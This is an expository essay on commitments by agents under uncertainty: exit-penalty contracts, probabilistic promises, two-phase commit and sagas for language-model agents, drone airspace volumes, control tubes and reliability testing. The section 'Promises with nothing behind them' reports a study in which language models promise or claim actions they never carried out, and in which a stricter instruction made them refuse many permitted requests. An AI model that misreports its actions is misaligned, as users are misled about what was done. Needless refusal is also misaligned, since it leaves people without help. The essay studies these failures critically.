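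Their worked example uses abstract buyers and sellers, but it also applies to haulage. A terminal needs a container moved, and a haulier can move it. Before the move, each will receive one outside offer. The terminal's offer from another haulier is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the haulier's offer from another customer anything from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the terminal expects to pay 50 and the haulier expects to earn 55. No binding price suits both, because the haulier wants at least 55 and the terminal will pay at most 50.

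Suppose the terminal and the haulier agree on a price of 52.5, with an exit penalty of 30 for the terminal and 20 for the haulier. The haulier decides first, and neither sees the other's outside offer. If the haulier stays, the terminal leaves only for an offer below 22.5, which it receives 22.5% of the time.

The haulier's choice is subtler. An outside offer above 72.5 beats the contract even after the penalty. But if the haulier stays, the terminal may leave, and the haulier then collects 30 and can still take the outside offer. With an offer of 80, leaving brings in 80 − 20 = 60, while staying brings in on average

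$$0.225 \times (80 + 30) + 0.775 \times 52.5 \approx 65.4$$

So the haulier stays, and leaves only for an offer above about 87. Sandholm and Lesser point out that this reluctance to go first can keep a contract alive when both parties would be better off without it. They prove that such contracts can still make deals possible that a binding contract can't, and this is one of them:

| | Terminal's expected cost | Haulier's expected income |
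|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 55 |
| Contract with exit penalties | 45.8 | 61.7 |

If the terminal's penalty is so high that it never backs out, the haulier's penalty has to be between 2.5 and about 34. Below that range the terminal would rather have no contract, and above it the haulier would. The terminal and the haulier negotiate the penalties themselves, whereas Tewari's designer had to guess how much a change of plan harms other people.

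For anyone planning around the delivery, though, the contract is less attractive than it looks in the table. The haulier stays 79% of the time and the terminal then stays 77.5%, so they carry out the contract only about 61% of the time. In the other 39% of cases, the penalties compensate the two parties, but a crane operator or rail yard that has made its own arrangements gets nothing unless it has a contract too. Even between the two parties, the one that leaves may gain less than the other loses.

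We can work out the 61% because the example assumes both sides know the range of each other's outside offers. Durfee and Singh object that the recipient of a promise usually doesn't know enough about the other agent to work out such a figure. The recipient knows the haulier will pay a penalty of 20 if it leaves, but still has to guess how often that will happen.

### Promising a probability

An agent can instead state the probability itself. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments*, write such a commitment as a pair (T, p). The agent undertakes to follow a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions in each situation, under which

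$$\Pr(\text{the promised condition holds at time } T) \geq p$$

Durfee and Singh give the example of a program that can promise an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5. Its user gets ready to receive the result if the program makes the first promise, but starts doing the analysis herself if it makes the second, in case the program fails.

In their account, an agent keeps a probabilistic promise by following a policy that would meet the stated probability, whatever the outcome. In one of their examples, a robot opens a gate for a person by flicking a switch, and each try works 70% of the time. Suppose the robot promises to open the gate with probability 0.9 and has time for two tries. Trying again if the first try fails gives a success probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, so a robot that follows this policy keeps its promise even on the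 9% of occasions when the gate stays shut. If it gives up after one failed try, it breaks its promise.

This seems fair to the robot, because no agent controls the outcomes of its actions. It also covers temptation. In the example, a crowd may gather near the switch and make staying there less worthwhile for the robot. The robot is allowed to plan in advance to leave if that happens, but it has to account for that chance when it calculates what probability to promise.

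The person at the gate, however, sees only whether it opens. An agent that promises 90% reliability but delivers 80% is hard to catch over a short period. It would typically keep 16 of 20 promises, and an honest agent would keep 16 or fewer about 13% of the time. Keeping only 80 of 100 promises would be strong evidence against the agent, since an honest one would keep that few only about once in 500 times. A party that deals with an agent only once has to depend on someone else's records.

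A more reliable promise isn't always worth more to the recipient. The crane operator in the earlier example should wait only if the truck is more than 75% likely to come, and otherwise should switch to other work and lose 5 minutes. Raising the probability from 50% to 70% therefore doesn't help the operator, but raising it from 70% to 90% cuts the expected loss from 5 minutes to 2. If the truck gives up the equivalent of 1.5 minutes to achieve this, for example by setting out earlier, the two have a combined net gain of 1.5 minutes.

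Zhang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For a fixed deadline, the recipient's benefit and the provider's loss both grow with p, each at a rate that never falls. The best joint promise is therefore always at one of a limited number of points, either where the provider's rate changes or at an end of the possible range. This makes it practical for the provider to offer a short menu of promises, each marked with its value to the provider. The recipient adds its own value to each and picks the highest total.

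The menu works because the two agents want to maximise their joint reward, like a chef and a waiter in the same restaurant. A haulier bargaining with a terminal would have a motive to misstate its values. The model also assumes that the condition stays true once it is met, which is reasonable for an open gate but not for a truck under a crane, which can drive off. A single deadline, T, also gives the recipient no information about earlier or later times. Zhang and colleagues have the recipient assume that the condition comes true exactly at T or never, so an operator who followed the model would treat a truck that is one minute late as lost.

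### Promises with nothing behind them

Some promises are impossible for an agent to keep. A chatbot that answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to run again until the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or setup could carry it out. It also counts two related failures, in which an agent claims to have set a reminder when it hasn't, or promises a reminder but doesn't use the reminder tool it has.

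One study gave language models 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and varied the tools and information each model had. Four fairly small open models, with no tools and no information about their own limits, failed in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4%, mostly by declining or asking a question. Every model sometimes promised an action without making the tool call needed to carry it out.

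Telling the open models plainly that they couldn't act between messages nearly halved their failures on impossible requests. It made no difference where a scheduling tool was available. A firmer instruction to call the tool or decline removed most failures, but led models to refuse many things they could have done. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones removed more failures with fewer needless refusals.

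There are reasons for some caution about the exact rates. The researchers wrote templates for about half the requests because they found almost no usable requests of this kind in public chat logs. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the replies, including its own. The checker accepted a promise if the model called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would count as a success. Still, an operator can run this check before anyone relies on the agent, whereas most of the other failures in this section can't be checked for in advance.

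### Two-phase commit

A traveller asks an agent to book a flight, a hotel and a hire car. The three are useful only together, and three different companies supply them. Database engineers have a standard method for making several separate systems all accept a change or all reject it, called two-phase commit. One program, the coordinator, runs it:

1. The coordinator asks the airline, the hotel and the car company whether each can make its booking.
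2. Each company that can do so sets aside the seat, room or car, records this where a crash won't erase it, and votes yes. A company that can't votes no.
3. If all three vote yes, the coordinator records the decision to go ahead and tells everyone to confirm. If any company votes no, or doesn't answer in time, the coordinator tells the others to release what they were holding.

A company can pull out on its own until it votes yes. Suppose all three vote yes, and the coordinator records "go ahead", tells the airline, and then crashes before telling the car company. The car company doesn't know how the others voted. If it releases the car, the traveller may have a flight and hotel but no car. If it confirms the car, it may charge the traveller for a trip that the coordinator cancelled because the hotel voted no. It therefore has to hold the car until it learns the decision.

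The car company could ask the others. If it reaches the airline, it learns the decision. But if the airline is also out of contact, the hotel can say only that it voted yes and is waiting too. Both companies are then stuck until the coordinator or the airline comes back. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives this blocking and the effort of coordination as its reasons for not using two-phase commit with language-model agents.

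In practice, a car company will limit how long it holds a car for a stranger's software, perhaps to fifteen minutes. This keeps the car from being tied up indefinitely but gives up the guarantee, because the hold may expire after the coordinator has told the airline to confirm. The method suits databases under one management, where nobody minds waiting a few seconds and an engineer can restart the coordinator.

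### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a different method in 1987 for transactions that take too long to keep everything on hold. A saga splits the work into steps that each take effect at once, and pairs each step with a compensating action that reverses it as far as possible. For the trip, the agent would proceed as follows:

1. It books the flight. The compensating action is to cancel the flight.
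2. It books the hotel. The compensating action is to cancel the room.
3. It tries to book the car and finds that none is available.
4. It cancels the room, then the flight, in the reverse of the order in which it booked them.

Undoing the steps in reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Nobody has to wait for a coordinator's decision, and the airline doesn't need to know about the hotel.

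But other people can act on the bookings before the agent cancels them. Suppose the agent books the hotel at 10:01 and finds out about the car at 10:05. In those four minutes, the hotel turns away another guest, and a colleague who sees the trip in a shared calendar buys a ticket to join it. Cancelling the room doesn't bring back the guest or refund the colleague. With two-phase commit, the colleague wouldn't have bought the ticket if the calendar showed only confirmed trips.

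A compensating action can itself go wrong. The airline may charge a fee, or its cancellation page may be down. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that compensation needs its own permissions and can fail. An agent that can't finish undoing a trip may leave the traveller with a flight and no hotel, which is the result the saga was supposed to prevent.

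The saga's compensating actions go only to the companies that took the bookings. To satisfy Cohen and Levesque's duty to notify, the agent must also know that the colleague was relying on the trip and have "tell the colleague" on its list of actions.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Both methods break down when a step can't be undone. An agent can't unsend an email, and an airline may refuse to refund a ticket. A saga then has no compensating action to run. Two-phase commit has trouble earlier, because each participant must be able to do everything short of the final step and then guarantee that step. A hotel can do this by holding a room, but a truck can't promise to be under crane 4 at 10:20, because another vehicle might spill its load on the road.

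If only one step is irreversible, the agent can leave it until every other step has succeeded. If two steps are irreversible, the second can still fail after the agent has committed to the first. Suppose a flight costs 200 and a hotel 80, and neither is refundable. If the agent books the flight first, the hotel then turns out to be unavailable 10% of the time, for an average loss of 0.10 × 200 = 20. If it books the hotel first, the flight then turns out to be unavailable 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.05 × 80 = 4. The agent should book the hotel first, though either order carries some risk.

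*Cordon* (2026) applies the idea of waiting to a whole task. Its design lets a language-model agent make reversible changes, such as edits to local files, but queues any action that affects the outside world. Once the agent has finished, the system checks the task as a whole and either releases the queued actions or discards them. This would stop an agent from emailing a customer about a refund that a later check rejects.

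The queue can't help when a later step needs the result of an earlier one. For example, an agent can't give the hotel a flight number while the flight booking is still in the queue. Queued actions may also fail one by one on release, which brings back the original problem. And if the queue holds messages to relying parties, they are notified later. The crane operator would rather hear "the truck may be late" at 10:10 than get a fully checked message at 10:19.

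### Transactions for language-model agents

SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng, applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. A saga depends on a reliable record of what the agent has done, which language models tend to lose track of in long tasks. SagaLLM keeps three records outside the model: the current state of things such as bookings, a log of every action and the reasons for it, and a map of which actions depend on which. Separate checking agents, each given only a short text, compare new plans with these records. If a booking fails, the system uses the map to determine what to cancel and in what order.

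Chang and Geng illustrate the design with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000, but they tested it on scheduling problems from their own benchmark. In one, a family must have Thanksgiving dinner ready at 6:00, with someone always at home to watch the oven. When a flight arrived three hours late, Claude 3.7 made a new plan that left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner to 6:30. All three constraints were in the text it had received.

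In another problem, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident at 1:00 triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's plan had one driver leave for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that changes the past can't run a saga, because it would cancel bookings it never made and lose track of ones it had made. Keeping a log outside the model is a sensible remedy.

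The results support SagaLLM itself much less strongly. Chang and Geng discuss individual schedules and give no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also describe the schedule from OpenAI's o1 model as feasible. That schedule gets everyone to the wedding by 2:40, in time for photographs at 3:00. SagaLLM's formula for the delay keeps the time already driven and triples the rest. For a 40-minute drive that began at 12:50, this gives 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes and an arrival at 2:30, the same as in o1's schedule. Chang and Geng's remaining complaint is that o1 didn't check whether the car had already passed the accident.

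These tests date from March 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. More importantly, the tests were about schedules. No agent had to cancel a real booking, pay a fee or deal with a company that had already acted on the booking, so the tests provide little evidence about how well compensation works.

Later systems address some problems that SagaLLM's tests left out, such as an agent not knowing whether an action succeeded. If the connection drops after the agent requests a car but before the reply arrives, trying again may leave the traveller with two cars, and giving up may leave a booking that nobody wants. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* stresses that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. The solution is for the company to record each request under a unique number, so that repeating it has no further effect. The agent can't provide this protection itself, however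 carefully it logs its requests. *Agent libOS* (2026) reaches a similar view from a survey of earlier systems, whose guarantees about outside effects all depend on specific mechanisms of limited scope. Its own system keeps evidence of what happened and leaves compensation to someone else.

Some definitions in this literature look optimistic. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agent's task as a transaction that either meets its conditions or has its effects rolled back or compensated, so that no invalid side effects remain. This is a reasonable goal for a program working on its own copy of some data, but if the program sends emails and buys tickets, the definition assumes that those actions can be reversed or compensated for, which is the hardest part of the problem.

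Undoing is harder still when several agents work at once. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) models a system that makes outside calls one at a time within each transaction, and undoes them in reverse order if the transaction fails. It proves that the calls then can't finish out of order. This makes the system slower, since three bookings that take two seconds each now take six seconds instead of two. The proof covers only the order of the calls, so it doesn't guarantee that an airline will agree to a refund.

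Proposals also differ on whether permission to take an action includes permission to undo it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats permission to act as including permission to compensate if the conditions for the action no longer hold. *Agent libOS* would require separate authorisation for each compensating action. Automatic permission gets the traveller's money back sooner, which may matter if a free cancellation period is about to end. But a cancellation can do more harm than the booking did. If a second agent has arranged a dinner for twelve at the hotel, cancelling the room may strand eleven people who had nothing to do with the missing car. The *Five-Plane* paper notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others that have acted since, and it describes compensation as the point where current systems fall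 furthest short of its design.

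## Publishing a plan as bounds and testing whether they hold

Undoing other people's arrangements is difficult and sometimes impossible, so it helps if an agent announces bounds that most disruptions won't break. Suppose the truck in the port aims for 10:20 and its arrival times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three minutes. It will arrive within half a minute of 10:20 only about 13% of the time, but between 10:15 and 10:25 about 90% of the time, and between 10:10 and 10:30 about 99.9% of the time.

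A bound also leaves the agent free to replan inside it. If the truck takes the west road and still arrives within the window, the crane operator doesn't have to rearrange anything. But the operator has to keep the crane ready for the whole window, so anyone relying on the plan needs to know how wide the bound is as well as how often the agent stays inside it.

### Booking volumes of airspace

Drone traffic management puts this idea into practice. Each operator uses a service supplier, software that files the operator's flight plans and exchanges them with other suppliers. The rules for the exchange are in F3548, the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), published by the technical standards organisation ASTM.

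An operator publishes a flight as one or more volumes, each a block of airspace with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. A drone carrying medicine 6 km at 15 metres per second might have eight volumes, each 750 metres long. The drone crosses each one in 50 seconds, so with a margin of 15 seconds at either end the operator books each for 80 seconds. A drone inspecting a bridge may have no fixed route, so its operator could book a single volume around the whole bridge for half an hour.

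Two flights conflict if their volumes share a point in space at the same time, and a supplier has to check for this before it accepts a flight. The regulator decides which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If overlap isn't allowed, whoever planned first keeps the space. The standard has no requirements on fairness, so a company could presumably book the best routes early.

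The size of a volume depends on how accurately the drone flies. ASTM's example combines three errors: in how the software defines the path, in how closely the drone follows it, and in the drone's estimate of its own position. If the three are independent and have standard deviations of, say, 2, 6 and 3 metres, the combined standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 6^2 + 3^2} = 7 \text{ metres}$$

A volume that extends 14 metres to either side of the path would contain the drone's sideways error 95% of the time. But the drone also has to be at the right height and arrive at the right time. If it meets each of these three bounds 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all three only 86% of the time. To meet all three 95% of the time, it has to meet each one about 98.3% of the time, and the volume then has to extend about 17 metres to either side.

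Under this arrangement, only the supplier that files the flight needs to know how the drone handles wind, because the others just have to stay out of the drone's volumes. According to ASTM, if suppliers shared conventional flight plans instead, each would need detailed knowledge of every drone, and those without it might have to treat accurate drones like inaccurate ones.

### What the 95% is a share of

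Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, quote the standard's requirement on conformance, which means staying within the announced limits. Operators must construct their volumes so that the drone is inside an activated one for at least 95% of total flight time, rather than on 95% of flights or in 95% of disruptions.

A drone that is inside its volumes 95% of the time can be outside them for 90 seconds of a thirty-minute flight. That could be one long excursion or ninety of a second each, which would affect a neighbouring flight very differently. If the operator adds up the time over many flights, nineteen flights entirely inside and one of the same length entirely outside would also give 95%. ASTM's overview mentions that a drone should also leave its volumes rarely enough, but the 95% figure doesn't limit how often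 it leaves, for how long or how far.

Suppose that twenty drones are in the air, that each just meets the requirement, and that their excursions are independent. The probability that all of them are inside their volumes at a given moment is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

On average, one of the twenty flights is outside its bounds at any time. For all twenty to be inside 95% of the time, each would have to be inside about 99.7% of the time. The 36% is the share of time that all twenty are inside, so we can't use it to work out on how many days all twenty flights go to plan.

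F3548 also has suppliers or operators monitor how well each operator's flights conform over time. Poor conformance may mean the operator has drawn the volumes too small or misjudged how well the drone flies. This monitoring helps correct ordinary inaccuracy, but an average over all flight time reveals little about disruptions, because a drone could meet the 95% requirement even if it left its volume every time a motor failed.

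### When a drone leaves its volume

Every flight in the system is in one of five states, and other suppliers learn different things in each.

| State | What has happened | What other suppliers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has found no forbidden conflict | The planned volumes |
| Activated | The operator has announced the start of the flight | That the volumes are now in use |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes, or the operator tried to start early, late or in the wrong place | Extra volumes showing where it may go, and its position on request if available |
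| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan | New volumes that replace all the old ones, and its position on request if available |
| Ended | The operator has finished with the airspace | Only that the plan is gone |

The supplier notifies other suppliers that have flights in or near the volumes or have subscribed to updates about the area. A shared directory helps suppliers find one another. It divides the airspace coarsely, so it catches every real overlap but sometimes also alerts a supplier whose flight is only nearby.

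Suppose a gust pushes the medicine drone out of its volume. Its supplier changes the flight's state to nonconforming, adds a volume covering the drone's expected route back, and notifies a nearby survey drone's supplier. If the medicine drone returns, its supplier removes the extra volume and changes the state back to activated. If it stays outside beyond a time limit, the flight becomes contingent. The operator or the software can also declare the flight contingent immediately, for example when a motor has failed.

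A contingent flight can't return to its old plan, even if the drone recovers. This lets other operators use the abandoned airspace without wondering whether the drone will come back.

The extra volumes have to cover everywhere the drone may go, so their usefulness depends on what has gone wrong. If the drone lands quickly by a known procedure, they can be small. If the operator has lost control completely, the supplier may only be able to show how far the drone could still fly. A drone with ten minutes of battery left, flying at 15 metres per second, could end up anywhere within 9 km, an area of about 250 square kilometres. Operators who file a lost-link procedure in advance can give others a much smaller volume.

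The supplier also treats a drone as nonconforming if its position reports stop for longer than a set time. This avoids part of the problem with unreliable messages, because if the drone's radio breaks, others can learn that something may be wrong without a message from the drone. But the reports come from the drone itself, so if its satellite receiver is wrong by 50 metres, the drone can be well outside its volume while every report places it inside.

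The software here in effect carries out Cohen and Levesque's duty to notify, but the standard leaves the response to others. Suppliers have to plan new flights around the extra volumes. If a volume covers a flight already in the air, that flight's operator decides whether to replan or dodge. The standard does not cover last-moment avoidance.

ASTM's safety analysis estimates that checking drones' plans against each other beforehand reduces mid-air collisions by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. The estimate depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones deviate from their plans, so the benefit is least certain where disruptions are common.

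### The proposed US rule

In the United States, an operator generally has to keep a drone within sight, with limited exceptions. On 7 August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a proposal, known as Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. It would rely on companies to provide much the same services as F3548's suppliers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, these services include checking planned flights against each other and monitoring conformance. An operator could hire a provider or act as its own.

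The trade publication DroneLife adds that the proposal includes alerts to others in the airspace when a drone behaves abnormally, and that a new Part 146 would regulate the providers. These alerts may be the most valuable part for someone relying on a drone's plan, because they would extend the duty to notify beyond the drone's own operator.

Congress gave the FAA sixteen months from the proposal's publication, until 7 December 2026, to finalize the rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the final version had been under review since 10 July at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that examines new regulations. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said that what is already public is very close to what is coming, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy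 rules*. The proposal is therefore a reasonable guide to the final requirements, but operators can't yet treat it as law.

Published volumes protect drones only from other drones that take part. F3548 can represent a crewed flight as a volume for drones to consider, but it doesn't otherwise deal with crewed aircraft. The US proposal would handle them separately by changing the right-of-way rules. AVweb notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

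### Proving how far an agent can stray

F3548 allows operators to size their volumes from past errors. Control engineers can sometimes prove a bound instead. They start with a planned path and work out the furthest the vehicle can be from it while its controller corrects for disturbances. All the points within that distance of the path form a tube. Anyone who stays out of the tube stays clear of the vehicle, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

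A simple version has one dimension. Let $e$ be the drone's distance from its path. The controller steers it back at a speed of $k$ times $e$, and wind pushes it sideways at a speed $w$ that is never more than $W$ in either direction:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -ke + w, \qquad |w| \leq W$$

When the drone is $W/k$ from its path, the controller steers it back at speed $W$, which is enough to cancel the strongest wind. A drone that starts within that distance therefore never goes beyond it, so the tube has radius $W/k$. If the wind pushes at up to 2 metres per second and $k$ is 0.5 per second, the radius is 4 metres.

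Real drones can't change speed instantly, so the calculation is harder. FaSTrack, a 2017 method from Berkeley, treats it as a game. The controller tries to keep the vehicle close to its path, while an imaginary opponent chooses the worst possible wind and the hardest path to follow that the planner could produce. The greatest distance the opponent can force between the vehicle and the path becomes the radius of the tube. The planner can then change the path in flight any number of times, provided it keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles, because the proven radius already allows for the hardest path it could produce.

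An agent always stays inside a tube of this kind if the tube's assumptions are true, whereas a 95% volume allows for some time outside. But the proof doesn't cover winds stronger than those it assumes. At 3 metres per second, the drone in the example could end up 6 metres from its path, and a neighbour who had left 5 metres would be in danger. Operators should publish the assumptions with the tube, since a disruption is often what makes them false.

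### How much traffic fits

A wide tube is safer for the agent that promises it, but it leaves less room for others. Suppose drones fly side by side through a corridor one kilometre wide, with 30 metres between neighbouring tubes. If each tube extends 15 metres to either side of the path, 17 drones fit. If it extends 30 metres to either side, 11 fit, and at 60 metres only 6 do. Doubling the height of each volume and how long it is booked would reduce the capacity further.

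The gaps matter because a drone can be just outside its volume, and F3548 doesn't set a minimum distance between volumes. Xue and colleagues modelled the collision risk for pairs of volumes that both lasted a minute. They assumed that each drone's position followed a bell curve and was inside its volume 95% of the time. They then added a gap:

| Layout | Risk per flight hour, no added gap | Added gap | Risk per flight hour with the gap |
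|---|---|---|---|
| Paths at an acute angle | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 500 feet | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Parallel paths, side by side | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 feet | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Without a gap, the parallel layout was 66 times as risky as the angled one, although both met the standard. A 100-foot gap reduced the parallel layout's risk by a factor of about 3,700, while a 500-foot gap reduced the angled layout's risk by a factor of only about 4. Xue and colleagues propose requiring suppliers to leave whatever distance is needed to meet a target level of safety.

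Accurate drones need smaller volumes. They also need smaller gaps between volumes, because a drone that spends 5% of its time outside its volume usually strays less far when the volume is small. In the angled layout with a 500-foot gap, the largest volumes that Xue and colleagues tried had more than twice the collision risk of the smallest.

These comparisons are more informative than the absolute values. The model multiplies the probability that two drones are close enough to collide by the time for which their volumes are both in use, so the result is closer to a share of time than to a count of collisions. The model also describes normal flight, and the drift of a drone with a failed motor won't follow a bell curve. Even under these favourable conditions, Xue and colleagues conclude that their method can support only low-density traffic, because the conflict-checking service achieves safety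 by reducing traffic density.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The controller that flies a drone best may be too complicated for anyone to verify, particularly if it includes a neural network. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture to deal with this problem. It has three parts:

1. A complex controller does the normal work and may contain errors.
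2. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the vehicle safe from a known set of situations.
3. A monitor checks continuously whether the vehicle is still in that set, and gives control to the simple controller before the vehicle leaves it.

The monitor has to act early. Suppose an inspection drone flies straight at the edge of its volume at speed $v$. The handover takes $\tau$ seconds, and the simple controller can then brake at a rate $a$. The monitor has to switch while the drone is still at least this far from the edge:

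$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 15 metres per second, with a half-second handover and braking of 3 metres per second squared, the drone travels 45 metres before stopping. At 10 metres per second, it travels about 22. A monitor that waited until the drone crossed the edge of the volume could report the exit but not prevent it.

An earlier edition of ASTM's guidance on this approach, which engineers call run-time assurance, advises keeping the recovery commands as simple as possible. If there are several recovery actions, designers should decide which comes first based on the aircraft's state, the likely outcomes and how long each action takes. Repeated handovers during one flight may mean the complex controller isn't working properly.

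The guidance also warns against false alarms. Suppose one flight in 10,000 really needs the simple controller, and the monitor also takes over unnecessarily on one flight in 1,000. Then about ten of every eleven handovers are false alarms. Each one may be safe for the drone but still ruin the plans of a person waiting for a delivery. But the handover makes the agent easier to predict in one respect, because people who can't foresee what the complex controller would do in an emergency may still learn that the drone will stop and land.

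The verification covers only what the simple controller does with correct information. If the monitor and both controllers use the same faulty position sensor, the monitor may fail to switch when it should.

### Agreeing on paths when messages arrive late

Drones flying close together may need to change their paths several times a minute, without a central program to check the new paths. Two drones can then choose the same gap at the same moment. If each commits to its path before it receives a message from the other, both will treat the gap as free.

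Robust MADER, a planner that an MIT group presented in 2023, deals with this by adding a waiting period. Each drone does the following:

1. It works out a new path that avoids every path it has heard about.
2. It broadcasts the new path, but continues to fly the old one.
3. For a fixed time, it checks the new path against any messages that arrive.
4. If it finds a conflict, it drops the new path. Otherwise it commits to the new path and broadcasts that decision.

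This is safe if the wait is at least as long as the longest message delay. Say that messages take up to 100 milliseconds and each drone waits 100 milliseconds before committing. Drone A broadcasts its path at time 0, and drone B broadcasts a conflicting one at 40. B receives A's message by 100 but can't commit until 140, so it has time to drop its path. The drone that broadcasts second always gets the first drone's message before its own wait ends. Sometimes both drones drop their new paths, but they only lose time, because their old paths are still clear of each other.

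If a message takes 150 milliseconds, the guarantee fails, because A commits at 100 milliseconds and B at 140, before either has heard from the other. A designer can allow for longer delays by choosing a longer wait, but the drones will then react more slowly to obstacles. As with the tube, the guarantee depends on a bound that a disruption might exceed, as a complete loss of radio contact would.

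The MIT group reported that Robust MADER avoided collisions in every simulation and hardware flight. A perfect record is encouraging, particularly when there is also a proof, but its strength as evidence depends on the number of trials.

### What a run of clean trials shows

If an agent breaks its bounds in a fraction $p$ of disruptions, the probability that it passes $n$ independent disrupted trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper bound on $p$ with 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5% and solve:

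$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, so many clean trials would occur less than 5% of the time. A single failure in the 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and it takes roughly 175 further clean trials to bring it back to 1%. For the twenty drones to have a 95% chance of all staying within their published bounds in a disruption, each could fail only about 0.26% of the time. To support that figure, an operator would need nearly 1,200 clean trials.

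Safety engineers use a similar measure for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shut-off valve. The international standard IEC 61508 calls an event that requires the equipment to act a "demand". If demands come no more than once a year, the standard limits the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. If they come more often, or the equipment has to act continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

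The standard has four safety integrity levels, each ten times as strict as the one before. The lowest requires a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10, and the highest below 1 in 10,000. By the rule above, 300 trials without a failure are just enough to support the second level's limit of 1 in 100, while the highest level would need about 30,000. The standard also has requirements for design and development, so tests alone are not enough.

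Failure on demand is a more useful measure for a relying party than a share of flight time, because it leaves out the long periods in which nothing goes wrong. But it requires a definition of failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success when an AI system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the matter to a person. That makes sense for safety, but the crane operator might think a truck that stops and calls for help has broken its promise, unless the promise was "arrives on time or tells you by 10:15".

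### Causing the faults on purpose

Waiting for disruptions to happen naturally takes too long. If a truck is disrupted on 10 of every 200 working days, observing 300 disrupted days would take about 24 years. Engineers therefore cause faults deliberately, a method called fault injection, and a test team could run 300 such trials in a week. They might cut a radio link, freeze a position reading, delay messages, or make a software tool return an error, and then record whether the agent stays within its bounds.

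The resulting bound applies to the mixture of faults the team chose. If the team ran 100 trials with each of three faults (lost links, blocked routes and frozen sensors) and the agent passed them all, the results support a failure rate below about 1% for that mixture, but only below about 3% for each fault. If most real disruptions are lost links, the 3% figure is more relevant. The results also provide no evidence about faults that nobody thought to inject.

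The choice of test cases can greatly change the result. Xue and colleagues found that collision risk varied by a factor of about 100 between their examples, and they recommend cases that are representative and sufficiently complex. A company should therefore disclose its test cases along with its results. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires applicants to name the set of encounters they simulated when they show that a drone's detect-and-avoid system keeps its distance from other aircraft.

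Repeating a test doesn't always add a new trial. If a simulator is deterministic, running the same fault 300 times produces the same result every time. Real tests can have the same weakness. Suppose a team runs ten trials a day for thirty days, and the weather decides whether all ten succeed or all ten fail. The 300 trials then give only thirty independent results, which support a bound of about 10%.

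### Failures with a shared cause

The twenty drones had a 36% chance of all being inside their volumes because we assumed that they strayed independently. Suppose instead that a strong wind pushes all of them out together 4% of the time, and that each also strays by itself about 1% of the time. Each drone is still inside 95% of the time, but all twenty are inside about 78% of the time. However, when all twenty are outside at once, other operators have the least free airspace to move into, so the bad moments are much worse, as they were for the ten trucks at the port.

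Shared causes of failure also weaken backup systems, such as a second monitor of the same design. Suppose each of two monitors misses 1% of the emergencies in which it should take over. If they fail independently, both miss about one emergency in 10,000. If 5% of each monitor's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a bug in shared code, both miss about one in 1,700.

Agents built on the same language model can also fail together. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which they often did, and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of individual agents to get a figure for the group. Other shared causes lie outside the agents, as when a power cut in San Francisco halted many driverless cars at once. Testing agents one at a time won't reveal these causes, however many trials a test team runs, so the team has to inject one fault into the whole fleet.

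Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence may no longer be valid once someone changes the model, prompt, tools or workflow, and that the affected parts then need new tests. If an operator updates the software every month and relies only on tests of the current version, supporting a 1% bound would require 300 disrupted trials a month without a failure. The operator could reasonably keep the results for parts that the update clearly didn't change, but would need to show that the parts don't affect each other.

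## Contingency plans filed in advance for aircraft that lose their control link

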